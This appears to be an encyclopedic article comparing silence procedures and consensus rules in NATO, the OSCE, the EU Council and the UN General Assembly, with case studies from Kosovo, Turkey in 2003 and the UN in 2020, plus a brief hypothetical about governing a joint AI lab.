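# Silence procedures and consensus-minus-one rules for breaking multilateral deadlock

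## Consensus, vetoes and deadlock

Consensus is a way of making decisions without a vote, in which a proposal passes if no member formally objects. Many international organizations work this way, including NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Because a single objection can block a proposal, every member has a veto. Deadlock occurs when members use their vetoes, or threaten to, and nobody gives way.

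Silence procedures and consensus-minus-one rules are two ways to ease deadlock without majority voting. In a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text counts as adopted unless a member objects in time, so every member keeps its veto. Under a consensus-minus-one rule, a body takes a decision without the consent of the one state whose conduct is at issue, so that state loses its veto on that matter.

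NATO is a military alliance of 32 North American and European states, based on a 1949 treaty. Its central promise is collective defence. Its main political body is the North Atlantic Council, where each member has a permanent representative.

The OSCE is larger and looser than NATO. Its 57 participating states include the United States, Canada, nearly all of Europe, Russia and the countries of Central Asia. It began as a Cold War conference, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which opened in 1973, and took its current name in 1995. Today it observes elections, runs field missions and hosts security talks between governments. NATO's members are allies, whereas the OSCE's include Russia and Ukraine, which are at war with each other. This partly explains why the same rule has produced such different records in the two organizations.

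### What counts as consensus

The CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), written by the governments that prepared the conference, defines consensus as the absence of any objection that a representative expresses and submits "as constituting an obstacle to the taking of the decision". A delegate can therefore complain about a text at length and have a formal reservation entered in the record without blocking it, unless the delegate also presents the objection as an obstacle.

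The OSCE's present *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) define consensus as the absence of any objection by a participating state to the adoption of a decision. A separate clause says that a delegation's absence does not count as an objection, so a state cannot block a decision by staying away.

NATO's founding treaty contains no comparable definition. In a 2024 memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), the analyst Leo Michel noted that the treaty gives almost no guidance on how the allies are to decide. The main exception is Article 10, which requires "unanimous agreement" to invite a new member. The rest is very settled custom. NATO says it has made all its decisions by consensus since 1949, without voting, in the Council and every committee below it. In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), this means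 that no government states an objection.

Unanimity is a stricter test because it requires every member, or at least every member that votes, to vote in favour. The Kosovo war of 1999 is the standard example of why the difference between not objecting and voting yes matters. When NATO was deciding whether to bomb Yugoslavia, polls put Greek opposition at about 95 percent. The Greek government raised no formal objection, and the operation went ahead, though Greece stayed out of the combat missions. Michel's *NATO Decisionmaking* (US National Defense University, 2003) argued that a show of hands might have forced Athens to vote against, and that one or two other reluctant allies might then have followed. That can't be tested, but a government that has to defend its decision at home can plainly explain silence more easily than a vote in favour.

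Majority voting does away with the individual veto. Michel illustrated this with the European Union's system of the time. Its 15 members shared 87 votes, with ten for each of the four largest states, two for Luxembourg, and numbers in between for the rest. A proposal needed 62 votes, so opponents needed 26 to stop it. Two of the largest states together had only 20 and had to find partners. The Union has since replaced those weights, but the same logic applies under any majority rule. The system Michel described still required unanimity for decisions with military or defence implications.

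That leaves abstention, where a member declines to take either side. Its effect depends entirely on the rule around it.

| Rule | A text passes when | Effect of a member that takes no side | Effect of one opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | no member formally objects | none; the text passes | blocks the text |
| Unanimity of all members | every member votes in favour | blocks the text | blocks the text |
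| Unanimity of those voting | every vote cast is in favour | none; the text can pass | blocks the text |
| Majority | enough votes are in favour | depends on how the rule counts abstentions | none, unless others join |

NATO does not vote, so its members cannot formally abstain. An ally with doubts says nothing, and the others treat its silence as consent.

### Why states accept it

Under a consensus rule, each government lets every other government block what it wants, and in return it cannot be outvoted. Few states will give up that protection on matters of war. Under NATO's rule, the other allies cannot make a member approve a position or take an action against its will. In 2003, after the allies quarrelled over Iraq, some US senators wanted to abolish the rule. US Secretary of State Colin Powell defended it, writing that no member, including the United States, would let the alliance decide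 on defence commitments without its agreement.

Consensus gives smaller states a further benefit, because an objection from San Marino blocks a decision just as one from the United States does. This gives some practical force to the CSCE's founding rules, which committed participants to meet as sovereign states "in conditions of full equality". Michel also credited the consensus rule with making allies consult widely before they propose anything, since they cannot take anyone's support for granted.

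Consensus also makes commitments harder to disown, a point Schlager (2020) emphasizes in *The Consensus Rule*, a brief for the US government commission that monitors compliance with the Helsinki agreements. OSCE commitments are politically binding, and a state that consented to one cannot later claim that it never agreed. States that joined after 1975 cannot claim this either, because they had to accept all existing commitments as a condition of entry. Members also cannot use reservations to exempt themselves. They may put their own interpretation of a text on record, but in the OSCE such a statement does not limit the consensus. Under majority voting, an outvoted state can always say that it never agreed to the commitment.

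Consensus has a reputation for slowness that the record only partly supports. NATO invoked its collective defence clause for the first time within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and during the Kosovo campaign the Council normally made decisions within 48 hours. Michel's later memo for FOI quotes two NATO experts who in 2010 blamed the alliance's sluggishness mainly on political disagreement and under-investment, and much less on its procedures. Their explanation has some merit, although the quick decisions came in emergencies, when the allies already had strong reasons to stand together. These cases are good evidence that consensus can be fast, but weaker evidence about what happens when one member wants to block a decision.

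### What one objection can stop

The OSCE requires consensus for nearly everything. Schlager's list includes new commitments, the budget, each state's share of the costs, the four senior posts, and the deployment, mandate and leadership of field missions. Russia has repeatedly used the veto this gives it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In December 2022 and again in June 2023, it agreed to renew the mission in Moldova for only six months instead of the usual year. In November 2023, Russia and Belarus vetoed Estonia as chair of the organization for 2024.

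The chair was in dispute again at the end of 2026. Under the OSCE's rules, the participating states normally choose it two years before the term begins, but when foreign ministers met in Lugano on 3 December 2026 they still had not agreed on a chair for January. Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway had offered to serve. According to ABC Color's *La OSCE abre su consejo ministerial con dudas* (2026), Russia routinely blocks members of NATO, Turkey was blocking Cyprus, and the European Union was blocking Georgia. Switzerland, which held the chair, had tried to resolve this with a package (OSCE, 2026) covering several years at once, so that each state would get something it wanted along with something it could tolerate. The meeting ended the next day without a deal, and Federalna's *Ministarski sastanak OSCE-a u Švicarskoj završen pozivom na očuvanje sposobnosti djelovanja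 organizacije* (2026) reported that talks would continue in Vienna.

The deadlock in this case is hard to attribute to a single spoiler, because the vetoes came from at least three sources and removing one would have left the others in place.

NATO has had fewer public blockages, but in late 2001 one ally stopped a proposal to plan for NATO support to humanitarian relief in Afghanistan. Michel did not name the ally, but said it was not the United States. Before NATO's 2024 Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles’ heel* argued that a single member could paralyse the alliance to Russia's benefit, and called for a majority voting procedure. Michel had considered majority voting two decades earlier and thought it unacceptable, because any formula the other allies would accept would leave at least a theoretical chance of outvoting the United States, which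 the US Congress would never tolerate.

A more basic obstacle to reform is that members can change a consensus rule only by consensus, so a state that benefits from its veto has to agree to lose it. The CSCE's founders wrote this requirement into their rules in 1973, and NATO is in the same position in practice. Schlager warned that if the OSCE dropped consensus for some lesser decisions, an aggrieved state could retaliate by withholding consent on matters that still required it, such as the budget.

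Formal objections are also a poor measure of the veto's effect, because some vetoes never produce one. Schlager notes that the OSCE's chair may shelve an important decision, without tabling it, merely because a state has threatened to deny consensus.

### Deadlock and the default outcome

The effect of a deadlock depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if states do not act or agree. This varies by issue, even within the same organization. A field mission closes when its mandate expires without agreement to renew it, while the post of chair falls vacant if states cannot agree on who should fill it. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, who chaired the Lugano meeting, said in Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026) that without a chair the organization would be paralysed and have to enter "a sort of transitional operating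 mode".

Budgets have a milder default, which the OSCE relied on for years. After 2021, Russia's war and American demands for deep cuts kept the participating states from agreeing on an annual budget. Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026) recounts that the organization carried on with monthly interim budgets, each at the 2021 level of spending. Nothing shut immediately, but prices rose while the budget did not, so the OSCE could afford a little less each year, and long-term planning became very difficult.

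The deadlock broke in March 2026 with a budget about 10 percent below that of 2021, which cut more than 100 of some 2,000 jobs. Washington had threatened to leave unless the cuts went through, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* (2026), which relied on a Reuters report from diplomatic sources. A budget for 2027 followed in November. Russia's envoy presented it as a concession to Moscow, which he had an obvious interest in doing. TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moscow joined the consensus because the drafters had taken its comments into account, and that spending on the OSCE's humanitarian institutions would stay at the 2026 level.

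Under consensus, the member least bothered by a failure to agree can hold out longest and demand concessions for its consent. A government that wanted a smaller OSCE lost little by waiting, because inflation was shrinking the organization anyway, while governments that wanted election observers and working field missions were worse off every month.

### A joint AI lab

The same questions would arise in a joint AI lab, which several states would own and govern together to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Such labs have been proposed, but none is known to exist. Members would want speed, because a security breach or a dangerous result during a model's training could call for a decision within hours. They would also want a right to object, because they would be supplying the money, the computing hardware and perhaps the sites, and would have to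 live with whatever the lab built. A government that will not let its allies outvote it on sending troops would probably also object to being outvoted on the release of a powerful AI system.

The members would also find it hard to avoid choosing a default. If they disagreed about whether a training run was safe, the run would either continue or pause while they argued, and those who preferred that default would have the stronger bargaining position.

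## How a silence procedure works, step by step

In a silence procedure, the chair carries out the last step of consensus by asking for objections in writing instead of holding a meeting. This gives ministries at home time to read the text before their government commits to it.

The steps are similar wherever states use the procedure, but bodies differ on who can start it, how long states have to object, what counts as an objection, and where the text goes after someone objects.

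### NATO

NATO allies have usually discussed a text for some time before it goes under silence. The Secretary General, any ally or the International Staff (the alliance's civilian officials) can propose a text, though in practice the staff takes the lead. The allies then sound each other out in committees and working groups, between national missions at headquarters, and in their capitals. According to Michel (2024), officials use this stage to identify likely objections and suggest compromises, and most decision-making happens before an issue reaches the North Atlantic Council.

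Some of these talks take place in smaller groups, which has caused resentment. In the 1980s and 1990s, senior American, British, French and German officials met informally as the "Quad" to discuss sensitive issues before raising them at NATO. Italy's annoyance led the four to begin including Italian officials case by case. In the early 2000s, the United States complained about suggestions that allies in the European Union should confer beforehand and perhaps act as a bloc. Both complaints make sense, because an ally that missed the earlier talks receives a finished text and a deadline, and by then it can do little except accept the text or object to it.

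The chair uses a silence procedure when NATO needs a written decision or statement but some representatives cannot yet give their government's authoritative position. The Secretary General does this in the Council, and committee chairs do it in their committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, the allies may use silence for any of the thousands of decisions that require consensus each year, from staff management to military operations.

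The North Atlantic Treaty sets no minimum period, so the chair sets the deadline. Consultations often take longer than the silence period. During the Kosovo campaign, the Council frequently shortened them by leaving out its subordinate committees, which, as Michel explained in 2003, kept sensitive discussions private and helped it decide quickly.

An ally breaks silence by notifying the International Staff of its objection in writing before the deadline. If no ally objects, the proposal counts as approved. After an objection, the proposal normally goes back to the relevant committee, which tries to find wording that every ally can accept. Neither the Secretary General nor the staff can overrule the objection. Michel thought that if an official tried to force a text past one ally, others would probably object too, for fear of losing the same protection later.

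By tradition, NATO does not publicly identify the ally that broke silence. The objector has to write to the staff, so the objection can be anonymous only to the public, although *To Protect the Pledge*, an article published by Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes it simply as anonymous. The public often finds out anyway, because governments leak each other's positions when they see an advantage, and sometimes the objector leaks its own.

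### The OSCE

NATO's silence procedure rests on custom, but the OSCE wrote its version down in 2006, in Annex 1 of its Rules of Procedure. Part A of the annex covers the Permanent Council, where ambassadors normally meet every week in Vienna, and the Forum for Security Co-operation, a separate decision-making body that also meets there weekly. Part B covers the Ministerial Council, where foreign ministers usually meet only once a year.

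In either case, the chair or any participating state can propose a draft, and states must do so in writing. The chair must then make sure that a working group or committee considers the draft, or that all participating states discuss it in some other way, before it comes up for adoption.

Under paragraph IV.1(A)5 of the rules, the states adopt decisions at meetings or, "if so determined by consensus", through silence. A state can therefore stop a text by refusing the use of silence or, later, by objecting to the text before the deadline. In the Permanent Council, the chair suggests the procedure during a meeting and names the exact time when the silence will expire. If no representative objects then, the draft goes under silence. In Michel's account, a NATO chair can simply opt for the procedure.

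A state that dislikes the text can always break silence later, but the extra veto also protects a state that has no settled view and wants a proper debate or more time. Part A sets no minimum period for the Permanent Council or the Forum. An ambassador who thinks the proposed deadline is too short can refuse the procedure immediately, and the chair then has to offer a longer one or wait for a meeting.

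A delegation has to be in the room to use this first veto. Under paragraph IV.1(A)4, absence does not count as an objection, so the other states can agree to use a silence procedure while a delegation is away. The absent state can still object to the text itself until the deadline.

Immediately after the meeting, the OSCE's Secretariat issues an interim text and attaches it to the meeting's official journal, so that every government has the same wording. The text has a temporary title and no decision number, to show that it is not yet in force.

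Under OSCE rules, a state breaks silence by sending the chair a written objection or amendment before the period expires. Even a small amendment stops adoption, so a delegation cannot suggest better wording and let the original pass if the others dislike the suggestion. The chair must then immediately tell all the states in writing that the decision has failed. The rules neither require the chair to name the objector nor prescribe what happens next, so the text's supporters can revise it, bring it to a meeting or drop it.

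A government with a milder complaint can still record a formal reservation or interpretative statement, because paragraph IV.1(A)6 extends that right to decisions made by silence. It must send the statement to the Secretariat in writing.

If nobody breaks silence, the chair tells the states so in writing as soon as the period ends. Under paragraph IV.1(A)7, the decision is dated the day the silence expired and enters into force that day, unless the text provides otherwise. The chair announces the decision at the next meeting, and the Secretariat then issues the final text with any reservations and statements. A decision can therefore be in force for several days before the OSCE publishes it. If administrative work cannot wait for publication, the chair may send the text to the OSCE office that has to act on it, for internal use only.

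### How the OSCE adopted its own rules

The OSCE used a silence procedure to adopt these rules. The states had been working on them since the ministers' 2005 decision in Ljubljana on making the organization more effective. By 24 October 2006 the draft was in its fourth revision, with a further correction.

The next day, the Permanent Council took up the draft at its 630th meeting and passed Decision No. 744 (OSCE, 2006). The Council asked its chair to send the draft to the Chairman-in-Office, the foreign minister of the state chairing the OSCE that year. It also recommended that the ministers adopt the draft through a silence period ending at noon Central European Time on Wednesday 1 November.

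This was the route that Part B of the annex now lays down for decisions between ministerial meetings. The chairing state circulates a draft, and once the states have reached or nearly reached consensus, the Permanent Council adopts a recommendation to the ministers. It normally does so at a meeting, but if it puts the recommendation under silence, the ministers' silence procedure cannot begin until that period ends. The Chairman-in-Office then writes to the other ministers through their delegations in Vienna, attaching the draft and giving the exact deadline, which must be at least five days after the letter is sent.

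The draft's five-day minimum was not yet in force, but the timetable allowed for it. The deadline was a week after the Permanent Council's meeting, so the chairman had about two days to send his letter and still give the ministers five days.

No state broke the silence, and the rules are dated 1 November 2006. Two states attached interpretative statements. Russia called the document "a useful, even if modest, step" and wanted further rules for the OSCE's institutions and field operations. Ukraine recorded its understanding that, after a silence procedure, a state delivers any such statement orally at the next meeting, straight after the chair announces the decision, and can add nothing once the Secretariat has circulated the final text. Without a cut-off, a government could let a decision pass in silence and attach its own interpretation weeks later.

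Under the annex, the Chairman-in-Office writes to the ministers after a ministerial silence procedure to confirm the result. The chair of the Permanent Council announces it at that body's next meeting, and the Chairman-in-Office announces it again when the ministers next meet. Ministers can also put a draft under silence while they are meeting, for example if some of them still need clearance from home. Between meetings, they may use the procedure to amend the Rules of Procedure.

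The adoption of the rules was an easy test of the silence procedure because the ambassadors had already agreed on the draft by consensus, and their foreign ministers only had to refrain from objecting. The procedure sped up the final stage by allowing the ministers to approve the text within a week instead of waiting for their annual meeting. It did not speed up the earlier negotiations, in which the draft went through four revisions.

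### The EU Council

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, lets its presidency start a silence procedure without asking the members first, but only for certain kinds of business. Article 12(2) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009) permits it for four purposes:

- replying to questions from members of the European Parliament
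- appointing members of two advisory bodies, the Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions
- deciding to consult other institutions where the EU treaties require it
- carrying out the common foreign and security policy through COREU, a network that foreign ministries use to exchange messages

Most of this is routine. For replies and appointments, the member states' ambassadors also examine the draft beforehand in a committee known as Coreper. When the Council of the European Union recast its rules in 2006, it said it was changing the written procedure to speed up this sort of work.

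Foreign policy differs from the other three uses because a text sent over COREU may be neither routine nor minor. The presidency sets every deadline according to urgency. The Council normally allows three working days for the other three uses but has stated no such norm for COREU, although members using the network must follow working methods that the Council agreed in 1995.

The Council of the European Union's *Simplified Written Procedure* (2026) is a notice that shows a routine silence procedure. Coreper examined a batch of draft replies to parliamentary questions on 22 July, and the Council's secretariat sent out the notice the next morning, a Thursday. Members had until 4 p.m. the following Monday to object by email, which is three working days counting the Thursday.

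The Council's silence procedure is separate from its ordinary written procedure, in which members vote in writing on urgent matters. The ordinary procedure requires more agreement to start. Either the Council must decide unanimously to use it, or Coreper must approve its use under the voting rule that applies to the act in question. If the European Commission brought the matter to the Council, the Commission must also agree.

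Article 12 allows any member to block a silence procedure by objecting, but it specifies no next step. The effect of an objection depends on the voting rule that would apply at a Council meeting. Where a majority is enough, the presidency can take the text to a meeting, and the objector may lose the vote. On foreign policy, where the Council usually needs unanimity, an objection to a COREU text is more likely to mean that the member will also block it at the meeting.

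### The UN General Assembly in 2020

The General Assembly can adopt texts by majority vote, so its problem differed from that of the other three bodies. In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic stopped its 193 members from gathering to vote. On 24 March its president, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande, proposed a temporary silence procedure, which would itself be adopted unless a member objected by noon on 27 March. None did, and he wrote to members the same day that the procedure had taken effect at 12:01 p.m. (UN General Assembly, 2020).

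Decision 74/544 authorized the President of the UN General Assembly to circulate drafts whenever he considered a full meeting impracticable. Under the Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020), he first had to consult the General Committee, which helps him organize the Assembly's work, and then allow at least 72 hours for objections. The authority lasted until the end of May, and the Assembly could extend it by the same procedure.

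The UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), a separate guide, described the procedure in more detail. The president's letter gave the exact deadline and attached the English text and any available cost information. The UN's document system normally carried the draft in all six official languages. A state objected by emailing the president a letter or a note verbale (a formal diplomatic note). The president then informed all members that the silence had been broken. He could pass the draft and the objections to its sponsors or to a facilitator for further talks, and could put a revised draft through another silence period of at least 72 hours.

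States that accepted a text with misgivings could explain their position in writing, much as they can at the OSCE. If an explanation arrived no later than an hour after the deadline, the president circulated it to everyone. Later explanations were posted on an online portal. States also kept the right to explain their position in person once the Assembly could meet again and formally take note of what it had adopted.

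Voting was not technically possible under this arrangement, so for a few months every member had a veto that the Assembly's normal rules do not give it. Members still adopted seven resolutions and 13 decisions between 27 March and 14 May, according to the UN's *Amid COVID-19 Pandemic, General Assembly, in Silence Procedure, Adopts 7 Resolutions*. Many of the decisions postponed or cancelled meetings that could not have taken place anyway. Some of the resolutions had more substance, such as one on global access to medicines and vaccines, though states had obvious reasons to agree on that in April 2020.

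Several states soon asked for a way to vote. On 23 April, Muhammad-Bande (2020) circulated a paper in which the UN Secretariat proposed adding an electronic ballot. If a member requested a vote during or after a silence procedure, and consensus could not be reached, the president could call a vote after consulting the main sponsors. He would give at least 24 hours' notice and keep the ballot open for at least an hour. The Secretariat thought 24 hours sufficient because members would already have had the text for three days.

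The UN General Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly, excluding elections* (2020) records that in June the president put a draft decision on voting to members under the silence procedure, and that it failed because at least one member broke the silence. As long as the Assembly could decide only by silence, a single member could block the adoption of any other method.

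The members extended the silence procedure to the end of August and met in person on 3 September to take note of the texts they had adopted. That autumn they returned to the question of voting in a plenary meeting where, unlike under the silence procedure, a single objection could not block a decision. Russia and China moved to refer the new draft elsewhere, but their motion failed, according to the UN's *General Assembly Debates Special Procedure for Voting during 'Exceptional' Circumstances*. The Assembly adopted the draft as decision 75/510 on 13 November.

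The new arrangement replaces silence with a majority vote, held remotely by electronic ballot, in which a majority of members must take part. According to the UN's *For Exceptional Circumstances, General Assembly Adopts Special Decision-Making Procedure*, members can see one another's votes during the last five minutes before the ballot closes. The Assembly may use the arrangement only when risks to delegates' safety rule out meeting in person for a prolonged period.

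### The settings compared

A 72-hour minimum silence period gives small missions time to get instructions from distant capitals, but it rules out the procedure for anything that needs an answer the same day. NATO's treaty sets no such minimum, so NATO can move faster, but a government's silence may mean only that nobody there read the text in time.

| Body | Who may start it | How long silence lasts | Form of an objection | Is the objector named? | What follows an objection |
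|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | the Secretary General or a committee chair | until the chair's deadline; the treaty sets no minimum | written notice to the International Staff | not officially, but names sometimes leak | the text normally returns to the committee |
| OSCE Permanent Council and Forum for Security Co-operation | the chair, at a meeting where no state objects to using silence | until an exact time given at that meeting; no minimum | written objection or amendment, sent to the chair | the rules do not require it | the chair tells all states that the decision has failed; no set next step |
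| OSCE Ministerial Council, between meetings | the Chairman-in-Office, after the Permanent Council recommends it | at least five days | written objection or amendment, sent to the chairing state | the rules do not require it | the chairing state tells all states that the decision has failed; no set next step |
| EU Council | the presidency, for four kinds of business | normally three working days; for COREU, as urgency demands | no set form; by email in the 2026 example | Article 12 does not require it | adoption by silence fails; no set next step |
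| UN General Assembly, March to August 2020 | the president, after consulting the General Committee | at least 72 hours | letter or note verbale, emailed to the president | the guide did not require it, but the president could pass objections to the sponsors | further talks, then possibly a revised text and a new round |

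## Why members keep silent, and what happens when one objects

A silence procedure leaves every member's veto in place, so it can ease a deadlock only if some members choose not to use theirs. They often have reason to hold back. At a meeting, an ambassador with doubts can ask awkward questions and hope that the chair withdraws the text. Under a silence procedure, the same ambassador has to object in writing before a deadline, without knowing whether anyone else will.

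### The cost of objecting

A government deciding whether to break silence weighs the harm the text would do it, compared with the default outcome, against the consequences of objecting. The objector may be isolated, be blamed for the failure, and get less help from the others the next time it wants something. If those consequences would be worse for it than the text, the government keeps silent, even if it would have been glad to see the text fail.

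The Congressional Research Service pointed out that silence can also spare a reluctant government a confrontation with its allies around the Council table and protect it from press reports that its policy is out of step with everyone else's. A government that thinks its allies have made up their minds can simply not send a letter of objection.

How risky it is to object depends heavily on whether other governments do too. The Congressional Research Service considers the procedure more likely to succeed when only one government would have to send the letter of objection, because that government may hold back to avoid isolation. Two or three objectors can share the blame and defend each other in public. A government that expects to stand alone may therefore drop an objection it would have made alongside others. It can also keep quiet if it expects another government to object and take the blame.

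Keeping silent can also cause trouble for a government, mainly at home, but NATO has several ways of reducing it. An ally that joins a consensus to launch an operation has no firm obligation to take part, as Michel noted in 2024. In October 2001, for example, the allies agreed on eight measures to help the United States after the September attacks, and each ally could contribute to some without having to act on all eight. Vague wording also helps, because it lets a government give its own public a milder account of what it has accepted.

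Letting members consent by silence makes agreement easier to reach, but the agreement may be worth less. In Afghanistan, some allies consented to the mission and then restricted where and how NATO commanders could use their troops. Michel thought the consensus rule arguably made it easier for allies to do this. Some military leaders complained that their soldiers were bearing more than their share of the danger. The restrictions became less common only after NATO commanders applied public and private pressure.

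### Greece and the Kosovo war

The Greek government's position in 1999 fits this account closely. The Greek public overwhelmingly opposed the bombing of Yugoslavia, so a vote in favour would have been very damaging at home. An objection would have been popular in Greece, but as the Congressional Research Service observed, the government knew that its allies wanted to take military action. By keeping silent, it avoided both voting for the bombing and opposing its allies.

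Greek silence was valuable to the other allies. They had first sought approval from the UN Security Council, but did not submit a resolution once Russia signalled that it would veto one. They then debated in the North Atlantic Council whether to go to war without UN approval, and decided that the consent of 19 governments would supply some legitimacy. A single objection would have removed it. Officials who took part in the debate told the Congressional Research Service that unanimous consent had mattered more than acting quickly. The allies put off military action for several days while civilians were dying in Kosovo.

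NATO also limited how often an uneasy ally had to make up its mind. Press reports at the time suggested that all 19 governments approved every target. In fact, the allies had sorted the targets into three phases before the war began:

- clearly military targets, such as air defences, airfields and troop concentrations
- infrastructure that civilians might also use, such as bridges and fuel depots
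- targets more closely tied to Serb repression, such as police headquarters, often in the middle of cities

Commanders needed the Council's consent to move from one phase to the next, but not to strike each target. Greece therefore had far fewer chances to object than it would have had if each target had needed consent.

The Council went further for the opening phase of the air campaign, authorizing the Secretary General, Javier Solana, to start, suspend or end a set of strikes that the allies had approved in advance, so they did not have to agree again on the day. Michel also credited Solana with reconciling the allies' views through a "summary of discussions", one of several techniques for not singling out any ally.

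Greece is only one case, and its government may not have kept silent only to avoid the consequences of objecting. It may also have preferred a NATO operation, in which it had some say, to an American one in which it had none.

### When silence is not consent

A silence procedure can record consent that a government never meant to give. Chairs often use it because some ambassadors still lack instructions, but that is also when silence is the weakest evidence of what their governments think. At a meeting, an ambassador without instructions can ask the others to wait. Under a silence procedure, the others cannot tell missing instructions from approval, and the deadline may pass while two ministries are still arguing about the text.

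A careful ambassador can guard against accidental consent by objecting to gain time. That protects the government, but it stops a text that the government might have accepted a day later. A very short deadline can therefore lead some members to consent by accident and others to object as a precaution. Small foreign ministries are more exposed to these mistakes because they have fewer people to read the texts.

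National law can make the problem worse, because a parliament may well need longer to vote than a silence period allows. According to Michel, military deployments outside NATO territory that do not fall under the alliance's collective defence clause require a simple parliamentary majority in Germany and a two-thirds majority in Hungary. This is manageable in NATO because a government's consent to an operation does not commit its troops, so parliament can vote afterwards. The problem would be more serious in an organization whose decisions bound every member as soon as silence expired.

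Secrecy makes objecting less risky. NATO does not officially name the ally that breaks silence, so an objector may lose goodwill among the other allies but escape blame from the press and voters.

Secrecy can also lead outsiders to blame the wrong government. During the Kosovo war, the press criticized France in particular for objecting to targets. According to General Wesley Clark, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and officials interviewed by the Congressional Research Service, the main resistance to striking targets in the later phases came from the Pentagon, the White House and the British government. France and others objected only occasionally. These were disputes over targeting, not broken silences, but they show that when outsiders cannot see which government is objecting, they may rely on reputation, and France was already known for being difficult.

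An organization could discourage casual objections by publishing the objector's name, but this would also discourage some serious ones, particularly from small states that depend on a larger member's goodwill. A government that has defended its objection in public may also find it harder to back down.

### Turkey, February 2003

Three NATO allies broke silence together during the dispute over Iraq in early 2003. The United States was preparing for war and wanted NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq and might have faced an Iraqi attack. It also wanted allies to replace some American troops in the Balkans that it might need elsewhere.

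When the American ambassador first raised the planning in late January, Belgium, France, Germany and, initially, Luxembourg resisted. They considered it premature and feared it would signal that NATO accepted the "logic of war". France and Germany were then opposing a UN resolution to authorize the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the three governments that held out also thought that agreeing would mean accepting that Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors, which they regarded as unproven.

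The proposal was modest, as it concerned defensive plans for an ally, but the objectors saw harm in what agreement would imply about a war they were trying to prevent. The embarrassment of writing a letter was therefore unlikely to deter them.

Secretary General George Robertson nevertheless used the silence procedure, and Belgium, France and Germany broke silence in writing. The sources differ on the order of events. The Congressional Research Service, which relied mainly on interviews with officials that spring, wrote that Robertson put the American request under silence and that Turkey asked for formal consultations only after the three had objected. Michel wrote that Turkey made its request on 10 February, before the three broke silence. Both accounts agree on who objected and how the dispute ended.

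The three governments' names soon leaked, and the argument continued in public for several days. Robertson's move had required each government either to give way or to oppose an ally's defence in writing, and with two others also objecting, none gave way.

The deadlock broke when the decision moved to NATO's Defence Planning Committee. The committee was created in 1963, and the other allies came to use it for most defence business after France left the alliance's integrated military structure in 1966. It also worked by consensus, but France did not sit on it, so French consent was not needed.

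In 1992 the allies had moved business the other way, taking up the monitoring of the arms embargo on Yugoslavia in the Council so that France could join the decision and send forces. Later operations in the Balkans followed that precedent. In 2003 the United States helped move Turkey's case back to the committee to get around France.

Germany was willing to approve the planning there, and Belgium, by then isolated, dropped its objection too. On 16 February the committee told NATO's military authorities to prepare the plans, and on 19 February it authorized them to carry out the agreed assistance. NATO sent radar aircraft, and the assistance also included Patriot missile defences and support against chemical and biological weapons.

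Belgium's change of position is good evidence that having allies in an objection matters. Neither account suggests that its government had changed its mind about Iraq in those few days, but it had lost both of its fellow objectors. Isolation was probably not the only reason, since Michel wrote that Belgium and Germany agreed to the move for various reasons and called it a face-saving compromise.

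The solution worked because France, the main objector, happened to be the one ally without a seat on a suitable committee. It could not have been used against Belgium or Germany, which had seats. The Congressional Research Service noted that the manoeuvre raised the question of whether Washington and other allies were trying to avoid or weaken consensus. France rejoined NATO's military structures in 2009, and NATO dissolved the committee in 2010 and gave its work to the Council, so the option no longer exists.

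The objectors also faced a backlash in Washington. In May 2003 Senator Jack Reed called for NATO to end its consensus rule and to allow the suspension of members that no longer supported its ideals. The Senate voted 96–0 for a resolution on NATO's enlargement that included a milder, non-binding recommendation that the president raise both the consensus rule and a possible suspension process with the other allies. Robertson called the episode "damage above, not below, the waterline".

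NATO has since reduced the risk of a repeat by agreeing more in advance. In 2023 the allies approved new defence plans for the alliance's northern, eastern and southern regions, so an ally that objects in a crisis can no longer prevent NATO from having a plan. Michel thought these plans, together with the wider powers he expected NATO's supreme commander to receive, would do much to correct the delays of 2003.

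### The UN's anniversary declaration, 2020

In June 2020, the objectors in the UN General Assembly wanted much less. Members had negotiated a declaration for the organization's 75th anniversary, and the Assembly's president put it under that year's temporary silence procedure. Britain broke the silence on behalf of itself, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States.

They objected only to the declaration's phrase about a shared vision of a common future, which they thought was too close to the language China's leader, Xi Jinping, uses to describe his foreign policy.

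The members settled the matter by changing the wording to "the common future of present and coming generations", and the Assembly formally adopted the text on 21 September 2020 as Resolution 75/1.

These states risked fairly little by objecting, because there were six of them and they could offer to accept the declaration once the phrase was removed. Their objection was also hard to ignore, because the text's supporters could not call a vote. Even if they could have, a divided vote would have undermined a declaration meant to show that the members were united.

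In this case the procedure worked as a last round of editing. The objection delayed the text and changed a sentence, and every member could then accept the result.

### Holds in the UN sanctions committees

UN sanctions committees also take many of their decisions by circulating a proposal and waiting for objections. Each committee consists of the Security Council's 15 members and works by consensus. A member that does not want to reject a proposal outright can place a hold on it, typically to ask for more information or more time. A hold with no time limit can have the same effect as a rejection, without the member having to reject the proposal openly.

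The committee on Iraq became the best-known example. The Security Council set it up in August 1990, when it imposed an embargo after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. From the end of 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian supplies, under UN supervision. The committee reviewed suppliers' contracts, and any member could put one on hold.

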